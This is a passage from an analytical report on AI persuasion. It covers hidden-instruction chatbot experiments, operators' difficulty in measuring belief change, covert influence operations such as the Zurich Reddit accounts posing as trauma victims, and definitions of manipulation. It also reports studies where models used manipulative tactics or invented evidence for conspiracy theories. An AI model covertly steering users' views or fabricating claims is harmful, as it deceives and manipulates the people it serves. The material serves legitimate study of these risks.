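The plausible range is 0.00 to 0.14 SD, so even the highest value is well under half of 0.36. Rarity alone would explain only a twofold gap between hidden and open persuasion, but the observed gap was more than tenfold.

Part of the remaining difference may be due to the effect fading over time. The open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, while many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within 24 hours of the survey, the exposure-corrected effect was 0.14 SD.

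| Group | Effect | Smaller than the row above by |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | |
| Hidden argument, people with an opening in the last day, corrected for exposure | 0.14 SD | a factor of 2.6 |
| Hidden argument, everyone, corrected for exposure | 0.07 SD | a factor of 2.1 |
| Hidden argument, everyone, uncorrected | 0.034 SD | a factor of 2.0 |

On these figures, weak acceptance, fading and missed exposure each at least halved the effect. But the 24-hour estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24 SD. The researchers also did not randomise who had a recent opening, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

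Acceptance was probably weak because the stealth conversations contained so little about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, a couple of sentences in a discussion of household budgets should have little effect.

The chatbots had larger effects in a separate test with 1,000 paid online participants. One open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 0.82 SD with the optional one, Claude Sonnet 5. Both effects are also larger than the 0.36 SD among the voters recruited by email, so regular survey-takers may be easier to persuade than other people.

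### Whether more exposure would have helped

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings to raise basic income changed their opinions more. To predict the number of openings, they replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instructions switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have raised the subject. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Yet the effect on opinion was no larger among people with more predicted openings.

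This result is weaker evidence against repetition than it may appear. The average of 0.034 SD came from about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, or 0.028 SD each. If each conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, or roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation in predicted openings. The measured figure was −0.003, with a plausible range of −0.045 to 0.038. The experiment can therefore rule out that each extra mention worked like an open conversation, but it does not show whether small effects accumulate.

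Answering that question would take many more mentions per person, and users already noticed the few they got. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more biased, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Users' negative reaction was mild during the study, since their trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change.

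Users rated the open conversation 1.55 SD more likely to be an attempt to persuade them. It was about 12 times as noticeable as the hidden arguments and about 11 times as persuasive. Users rated the two in different settings, so the comparison is loose, but hiding the persuasion does not seem to have produced much more opinion change for a given amount of suspicion.

### Limits in both directions

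Persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They chose an issue on which opinion should be easy to change and added features that steered people towards it. Their volunteers were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the people they invited enrolled. On a subject such as abortion, which came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations, a chatbot would have had far fewer chances to persuade people.

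Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The instructions were restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the arguments began, and an assistant that has helped someone for years might have more influence.

Persuasion training alone would probably not close the gap. A 51 per cent gain, the largest from a reward model in the 2025 British experiments, would raise the hidden effect from 0.034 to 0.051 SD, still about a seventh of the effect of the open conversation. More forceful instructions might achieve more. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to defend social media. Those people moved 0.17 SD further in favour of social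 media than people who got a balanced account. But payment ensured that people had these conversations, and an ordinary chatbot company could not rely on that.

The chatbot also argued against basic income to 903 people and for it to 519, whereas a company that wanted to increase support would argue only for it. Arguments for basic income had the larger effect (0.057 SD, compared with 0.022 for arguments against), though the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. An effect of this size could still decide a close vote if enough voters used the chatbot.

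### The difficulty of getting an audience

An operator without a popular chatbot has to persuade people to start a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls this step "receive" and separates it from the later step, "accept", following the political scientist John Zaller. In the paper's two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos.

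They then tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. An advertisement offering $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The chatbot's lasting effect in the first survey experiment was about 5 percentage points. If both figures held for 130 million American adults, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or about 0.04 percentage points of support among those adults.

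The paper's best-known result is that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. This ranking depends on different assumptions about the two methods. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for the video and assumed that the chatbot kept its full effect. With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points. At 5 cents per view, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, and the true ranking is unknown until someone measures both methods in the field.

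PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* suggests that scepticism towards AI could also make its arguments less persuasive outside a study. In the first survey experiment, though, a chatbot that introduced itself as human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, getting attention is difficult, and changing an existing view is harder still. The field experiment, published almost three months later, supports the point about attention. The claim about existing views fits the evidence less well, because one open conversation shifted the vote on basic income by 21 points among people the chatbot was mostly arguing against. Changing minds seems hard mainly when the operator cannot hold someone's attention long enough to make a full argument.

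### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot has its best chance to change political beliefs in conversations about politics, but few conversations are political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. At 0.51 per cent, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. In the field experiment, 0.74 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

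People talk to chatbots about politics much more often when an election is close. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share. An average over an ordinary week therefore understates a chatbot's opportunity to influence a vote, and the effect of an argument made on Election Day has little time to fade before the person votes.

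Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reached the same conclusion from an earlier analysis. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so a biased answer could have more effect there than in a race for governor. The figures cover one company's users and count conversations, not people, so they don't show what share of voters asked a chatbot for advice.

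### How long the changes last

In the 2025 British experiments, about two fifths of the immediate effect remained after a month. Later studies followed people for longer.

| Persuasion | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden defence of social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 3 weeks | 58% |
| The same | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | 9 weeks | 16% |
| Chatbot on immigration | 0.36 scale points | 0.21 scale points | 5 weeks | 57% |
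| AI in the contest with experts | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Humans in the same contest | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The figures in the first two rows come from Velez and colleagues, and those in the third from Chen and colleagues. How much of an effect persists also depends on how it is measured. On a yes-or-no version of one question in the immigration study, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38 per cent of it persisted instead of 57 per cent.

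Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 contest participants again in September 2026. The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect could no longer be distinguished from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The loss seems to slow down. If 60 per cent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months. In the contest, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months, and the low end of the plausible range was 3 per cent. The studies used different issues and participants, but such a large difference suggests that most of the change fades quickly while a small part stays. This favours persuading people shortly before a decision rather than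 long before it.

### Competing messages

None of these experiments exposed the same person to two opposing persuaders. In a real campaign, the railway's opponents can use a chatbot too. Suppose each side's chatbot moves the people it reaches 10 points towards its side, and the city reaches 20 per cent of residents while its opponents reach 10 per cent. If the effects add up, average support rises by 2 − 1 = 1 point. If both sides had equal reach and equally persuasive chatbots, average support would not change, however large each chatbot's effect was.

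The effects of opposing messages may not simply add up. Someone who hears both cases might trust neither, or might remember only the more recent one. The second persuader could also rebut the first one's claims directly, which did not happen to any chatbot in these experiments. Long-term follow-ups include some competition, because participants spend the months in between among friends, news and campaigns that may disagree with the chatbot, but the results don't show how much of any decline is due to competition rather than forgetting.

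Competition would not necessarily protect the public from the companies that make the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, the developers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Fewer and noisier labels

Low exposure and small effects also make it harder for an operator to learn which messages work. In the field experiment, the stealth group had 92,308 conversations, but the chatbot argued its assigned side in about 1,700 of them. At that rate, an operator would have needed about 46,000 people over the same eight weeks to collect 56,283 persuasive conversations, the number used to train the British reward model.

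Those conversations would also produce poor labels. Suppose an operator compares two chatbots, one of which is a fifth more persuasive than the other. With open conversations, their effects would differ by about 0.07 SD, and detecting that difference at the precision of the field experiment would take about 1,600 people. With hidden arguments, the difference would be about 0.007 SD. Detecting it would take about 140,000 people for eight weeks, so the operator could complete only six rounds a year.

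More frequent surveys would not solve the problem. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income every week during the treatment period. The seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 0.02. An operator who adjusted the instructions after each survey would have been responding almost entirely to chance error.

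A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find 140,000 of them, so the shortage of exposures mainly constrains smaller operators. The company would still have to measure what those users believe. Asking them repeatedly about basic income could reveal the company's purpose, and the people willing to answer might not be typical.

Training a chatbot on a substitute for belief change, such as user approval, could make it less persuasive. The researchers took 437 opening messages from real conversations and compared the chatbot's brief, hidden arguments with replies written under instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the hidden arguments 0.41 SD higher. Where the openly persuasive reply did not mention basic income, the two scored about the same. Training on user approval would therefore tend to make the chatbot argue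 less.

An operator could instead optimise messages in paid tests and then release the result, but what works in those tests may not work in ordinary use. Paid conversations favour long arguments full of facts, and ordinary use leaves little room for them. Even a test built from real messages can mislead. Before their experiment began, Velez and colleagues used software to refine the chatbot's hidden instructions until it raised basic income often and naturally in replayed conversations. On 100 new opening messages, it did so 30 per cent of the time when arguing in favour and 23 per cent when arguing against. In live use, it raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, perhaps because the earlier conversations had included paid tasks such as researching economic data.

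## Documented use by campaigns, companies and states

American election campaigns are the clearest documented case of measuring people's opinions and using the results to revise messages. Most other known operators wrote messages with AI and counted posts or replies, but nobody has published evidence that they measured what people believed.

| Operator | Target | What it measured | Did the results change the content? | Evidence that belief moved |
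|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns testing advertisements | Vote choice | Survey answers, with a control group | Yes | In surveys only |
| AI texting firms, 2026 | Support for a candidate | Replies and voters' concerns | Yes, by their own account | None published |
| University of Zurich researchers | Any change in a person's stated view | That person's public statement | Earlier statements trained one version | Some, without a control group |
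| GoLaxy, a Chinese company | Opinion that suits the Chinese government | Personal data and public sentiment | Not shown | None published |
| Covert accounts that AI companies closed | Various political causes | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | None published |

### Performance and effectiveness

American military doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which show whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the situation changed as intended. In an influence campaign, the number of posts published is a measure of performance, while the change in the share of the audience that holds the target belief is a measure of effectiveness.

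Evaluators can count posts from their own records the day the posts go out, but to measure effectiveness they have to question people who may live under a hostile government and distrust strangers who ask about politics. They also need a comparison group that did not get the messages, which is hard to find when a broadcast reaches everyone. A covert operator who runs a survey risks exposing the campaign.

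Reliably detecting a 1-percentage-point change in the share of people who support something takes about 39,000 people per group, even with honest answers and a clean control group. An evaluator who has to report progress every month will find it much easier to report the number of posts than a change in opinion.

### American campaigns in 2024 and 2026

The archive of tests from 2018 and 2020 shows that campaigns were already testing advertisements against control groups. Future Forward, the main super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, did this on a larger scale in 2024. A super PAC can raise unlimited money but is formally independent of the candidate. In October 2024, The New York Times reported that the group had tested thousands of messages and advertisements and ranked them by their effect on voters. According to the newspaper, the group told other Democrats near the end of the race that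 calling Donald Trump a fascist was not very persuasive. Messages that contrasted him with Harris's plans had done better.

In this case, survey results influenced what a campaign advised people to say. Harris's loss does not show that the tests failed, because nobody knows how she would have done with untested advertisements.

By the 2026 midterms, AI had become a common way to make advertisements. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that researchers had identified at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced political advertisements by September. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the later total of $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, and that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. This implies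 spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so part of the growth may come from researchers finding more of these advertisements.

Spending on all political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI advertisements made up less than 3 per cent of it. These totals do not separate tested advertisements from untested ones, and a campaign can use AI to make a video cheaply without ever testing it.

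AI text messaging comes closer to a feedback loop. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. The software records what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. But knowing what voters care about is different from knowing whom they support. A campaign might learn that many voters ask about hospital closures and start talking about hospitals, without finding out whether this wins anyone over.

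The firms' published figures measure engagement. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of the people it contacts reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 per cent of those contacted have a conversation of that length. The firm had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns also use these chatbots to try to change voters' minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's average effect was 12.9 points. If each voter who replied moved by that much, average opinion among everyone the campaign texted would rise by 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points, and some of that would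 fade before the vote.

### The undisclosed Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. People there post an opinion for others to challenge and publicly award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

A delta has advantages over a survey answer as a label, because nobody pays the poster to give it and the poster does not know that a researcher is watching. However, a poster can award one after making only a small concession. In a discussion that the researchers use as an illustration, the poster awards a delta to someone for raising factors the poster had ignored, which is far less than abandoning the original opinion.

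*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports results for 478 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI.

| Who replied | Comments that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's inferred age, politics and other traits | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5 to 14% |
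| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The version fine-tuned on feedback did worst, finishing 8 points behind the version that saw only the post. If the groups were equally large, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't. The gap may also be due to the models rather than the training, because the fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Still, the result fits the British experiments, in which imitating successful conversations barely helped. Personal data made little difference here too.

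The comparison between AI and humans is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign human users to posts. They also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts the AI had answered because those posts were later deleted. If the human figure includes comments on posts that were deleted before their authors could award a delta, the comparison is biased in the AI's favour.

The success rate also depends on which comments are counted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 AI comments, or about 8 per cent. This larger total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. The AI accounts did better than the human average on either count, but the experiment had no control group of posters who got no AI reply, and it did not measure whether the changes of view lasted.

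Invented identities may explain some of the AI's success. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who believes such a claim may be persuaded by the writer's supposed experience as well as by the argument. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

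After the experiment became public, critics objected that the forum's users had not consented. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning.

### What the GoLaxy documents establish

A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company, in 2010, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*. In September 2025, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages of documents about GoLaxy's work.

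GoLaxy publicly advertised that it gathered data and analysed public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. In the documents, it privately claimed that it could reshape public opinion on the Chinese government's behalf, according to a New York Times report republished by the AI Incident Database. The company also described how precisely its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could target individual internet users.

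The researchers who studied the documents concluded that GoLaxy had put at least some of this into practice. DiMolfetta, in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*, reports that they found the company had built profiles of at least 117 sitting American lawmakers and more than 2,000 other political figures and opinion leaders. Militarnyi reports that they also found campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

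A profile is evidence of data collection but does not show that GoLaxy ever sent the person a message. The campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan would be evidence of messages, but not of how many people read them or changed their minds. A company that sells influence to a government has a reason to exaggerate, so GoLaxy's own account of what GoPro can do is weak evidence that it works.

Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, describe a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale", but Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, writes more cautiously that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The documents are good evidence that a company with state links wanted to build precisely targeted propaganda and collected data for it. None of these findings shows that the company measured changes in belief and used them to improve its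 messages.

### Covert accounts that AI companies closed

AI companies can see what an operator asks their models to write, and can sometimes trace the text to social media. They rarely know what readers thought, so their reports mostly describe reach.

OpenAI published its first such report in May 2024 and rated five operations on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that lead to concrete action, such as a policy change, or call for violence. According to Tadepalli, none of the five scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. An operator that used reply counts as feedback would have been learning from its own replies.

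Low scores are good evidence that these operations did not change public opinion, since hardly anyone saw the posts. High scores would be weaker evidence that they did, since people also share posts to mock them.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like, share or answer other people's posts, so the operation responded to its audience in at least a basic way. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. No post went viral, but the operators seemed to want lasting contact more than a large audience. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

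OpenAI reported in June 2025 that members of a Chinese network had used ChatGPT to write an internal performance review, a rare example of operators assessing themselves. The review described in detail how they had set up and run the operation. Military doctrine would class this record of work done as evidence of performance.

These reports cover only the operators that the companies caught. More careful operators may escape notice, and those that run an open model on their own computers leave no record with an AI company.

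### The dispute over missing evidence

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but he finds almost none. Campaigns acknowledged that their AI advertisements were not very effective, few voters answered the chatbots, and covert operations struggled to find an audience. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they convinced anyone. His explanation is that volunteers in experiments give the AI attention and trust that people elsewhere do not.

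He thinks the election results are the strongest evidence. Republicans bought most of the AI advertising, so if it had worked, they should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races.

This test could not have detected an effect of AI advertising of a realistic size, though its results count against a huge one. In 2020, the average advertisement in races below the presidency moved vote choice by 1.2 points in a survey. If AI advertisements were 50% more persuasive, every voter saw one in place of an ordinary advertisement, and none of the effect faded, Republicans would gain an extra 0.6 points, which a 4-point polling error could easily hide. The polls would also have already captured any persuasion that happened before the last interviews.

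Small effects are hard to detect even with a control group. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment in which hidden arguments moved a yes-or-no vote by an estimated 1 point, and the researchers could not rule out zero. An outsider with only polls could not have detected a change that small.

Covert persuasion can also work without being noticed. The Zurich researchers say that no forum user voiced a suspicion that AI had written their accounts' comments. The deltas those accounts earned are some evidence that an unknown account can change someone's mind, which Tadepalli doubts, though people go to that forum to have their opinions challenged.

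It is easier to hide who wrote a message than to hide that millions of people read it. The lack of visible evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that covert posts have changed the beliefs of whole populations, but little reason to doubt that they have influenced small groups. It also gives less reason to doubt that a company has influenced users through a popular chatbot, because those conversations are not public.

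By contrast, Olejnik (2026) states in *Weaponising AI* that AI persuasion is already affecting electoral politics, and stresses that language models can produce large volumes of authoritative-sounding information. But producing more text does not mean more people will read it. Linch takes a middle position, judging AI to be more persuasive overall than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, but warns that ethical limits may keep researchers from seeing everything the models can do.

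Texting firms could settle part of the dispute by running an experiment on voters who reply to their messages. A firm could randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that argues for the candidate and half to one that only explains how to vote. An unconnected pollster could later ask both groups whom they support. Including the great majority of voters who never reply would dilute the effect. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,400 people per group. Vector Political's conversations in the first half of 2026 would provide roughly enough people if a third of those voters answered the survey. But firms told NPR that their clients are reluctant to disclose that they use AI, so a campaign that ran this test might never publish the result.

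## When optimised persuasion is manipulation, and what restrains it

Some people would call a campaign manipulative if it hid from voters that they were texting a chatbot, even if the chatbot told only the truth. Others would object only if the chatbot lied. Anyone who wants to restrain manipulation has to decide whether such concealment counts, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

### What makes influence manipulative

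Most accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people do not notice and could not easily notice. This definition fits a secret sponsor or a subliminal image, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips still seem manipulative even though people usually notice them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the moral objection that if influence stops being manipulation once someone exposes it, the burden of preventing manipulation shifts from the manipulator to the victims.

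Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading of this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, while a loose one covers any influence that is not a rational argument, including graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account instead requires deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It covers both lies and guilt trips but does not explain what they have in common.

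Klenk considers influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the listener. A fraudster, for example, will tell the truth or lie, whichever gets the money. Because this definition requires indifference to revealing reasons but no intention to deceive, it can also apply to software.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give a definition meant for testing AI systems. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. They distinguish the harm done by the process of manipulation, which occurs whatever the result, from harm done by the outcome of persuasion. Honest persuasion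 can also have a harmful outcome, for example if someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child with an unknown allergy.

### Three cases

Suppose a health agency trains a vaccine chatbot to change beliefs but lets it make only true statements. A political campaign writes several honest advertisements that give voters reasons, tests them and runs the one that performs best. Someone else runs a bot that finds a different falsehood to persuade each listener.

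| Account | Truthful vaccine chatbot | Honest tested advertisement | Tailored falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | If it hides its purpose | No | Yes |
| Bypassing reason (strict) | No | No | No |
| Deception or exploiting weakness | If its true statements mislead | No | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | If it misrepresents the evidence or exploits biases | No | Yes |

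Defining manipulation strictly as bypassing reason excludes the clearest case, manipulation by false information. Someone who refuses a vaccine because they were falsely told it contains mercury is reasoning well from what they were told.

The vaccine chatbot is harder to judge. Suppose a parent asks whether a vaccine is safe. The chatbot could say only that serious reactions are rare, or it could add that most of them happen to children with a particular allergy. If the short answer raises willingness to vaccinate by 6 points and the full one by 4 (invented figures), training will favour the short answer. That answer is true, but it leaves out what the parent of an allergic child needs to know.

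Klenk suggests a test that would detect this. An evaluator compares the system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treats a difference as a sign of indifference. Here, the difference is that the system left out the sentence about the allergy.

### Is optimising for belief change manipulative in itself?

Klenk's account suggests an argument that would condemn the vaccine chatbot even if it never left anything out.

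1. A belief-shift reward depends on how far a message moves belief, and not on whether the message is true or gives a good reason.
2. An optimiser that uses this reward therefore chooses messages because they work, and not because they reveal reasons.
3. Influence chosen in this way is manipulation, whatever the message says.

The first premise is true of a pure belief-shift reward, but it matters only if bad reasons can change people's minds too.

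The second premise does not account for messages that pass through several stages of selection. The campaign's staff put each advertisement on the shortlist because they thought it gave voters a good reason, and they used the test only to choose among them. Both aims explain the final choice. This defence is much weaker for an operator who automates everything. Klenk describes website owners who let testing software install whichever design wins, even if it turns out to contain a trick. They do not intend to trick anyone, but on his account they may still be acting manipulatively because they do not care how the design works.

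The third premise seems too broad. A physics teacher who tries three explanations and keeps the one that leads the most pupils to the right answer is also selecting explanations by their effect on belief, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. Klenk himself sees a risk that his account makes all generative AI manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

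Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes Klenk's view that YouTube's "watch next" recommendations are manipulative because nothing constrains how the system achieves its goal. The system never checks whether an extremist video gives the user any reason to watch. If Klenk is right, a suitable constraint on content should prevent the manipulation.

A ban on false statements is not enough, because it permits the short answer about vaccine safety. The constraint also has to cover misleading omissions, and it has to exclude false and misleading messages entirely rather than penalise them. Under a penalty like the one in the Old Bailey experiments, a lie is still worth telling if it moves belief far enough. Within these limits, choosing the clearest of several fair answers seems compatible with respect for the listener's reasons. The argument therefore works only against optimisation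 without such limits.

A manipulative message may still be justified. Many philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

### Does manipulation persuade better?

Whether an unconstrained optimiser would learn to manipulate depends partly on whether manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, while another was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

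In the policy conversations, a language model checked each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of those from the other version. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On some measures in finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better. A reward for changing beliefs might therefore favour these tactics on some subjects but not others.

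The results also weaken the case for predicting harm by counting tactics, since how often the model used them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. The count also leaves out most plain falsehoods, so a bot that calmly invented a statistic could score zero.

### Does the truth persuade better?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested falsehood more directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, which had to be between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side assigned at random. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The chatbots were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

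| Experiment and model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
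| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these models did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. The experiments had no control group, so belief change was measured only from before to after the conversation, but whether the model argued for or against the theory was randomised.

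The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it more often led people to abandon it.

Participants did not seem to recognise when the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracies stronger than those against (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversations. The median conversation lasted about five minutes, which leaves little time to check a dozen claims. So an operator who rewards a chatbot for shifting beliefs can't rely on the audience to make that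 reward favour the truth.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by no more than 8.8 points with any model. These were stated intentions, but they suggest false beliefs may spread less readily from person to person than corrections do.

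### What an accuracy instruction changed

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at arguing against them. The result supports the reply that constraints on content can make optimised persuasion favour good reasons.

The average rise in belief dropped from 11.9 to 4.6 points for two reasons, which a rough calculation suggests contributed about equally. First, the chatbot did not try to promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Second, in the remaining conversations, the chatbot argued for the theory but had weaker material, and belief rose by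 nearly 8 points.

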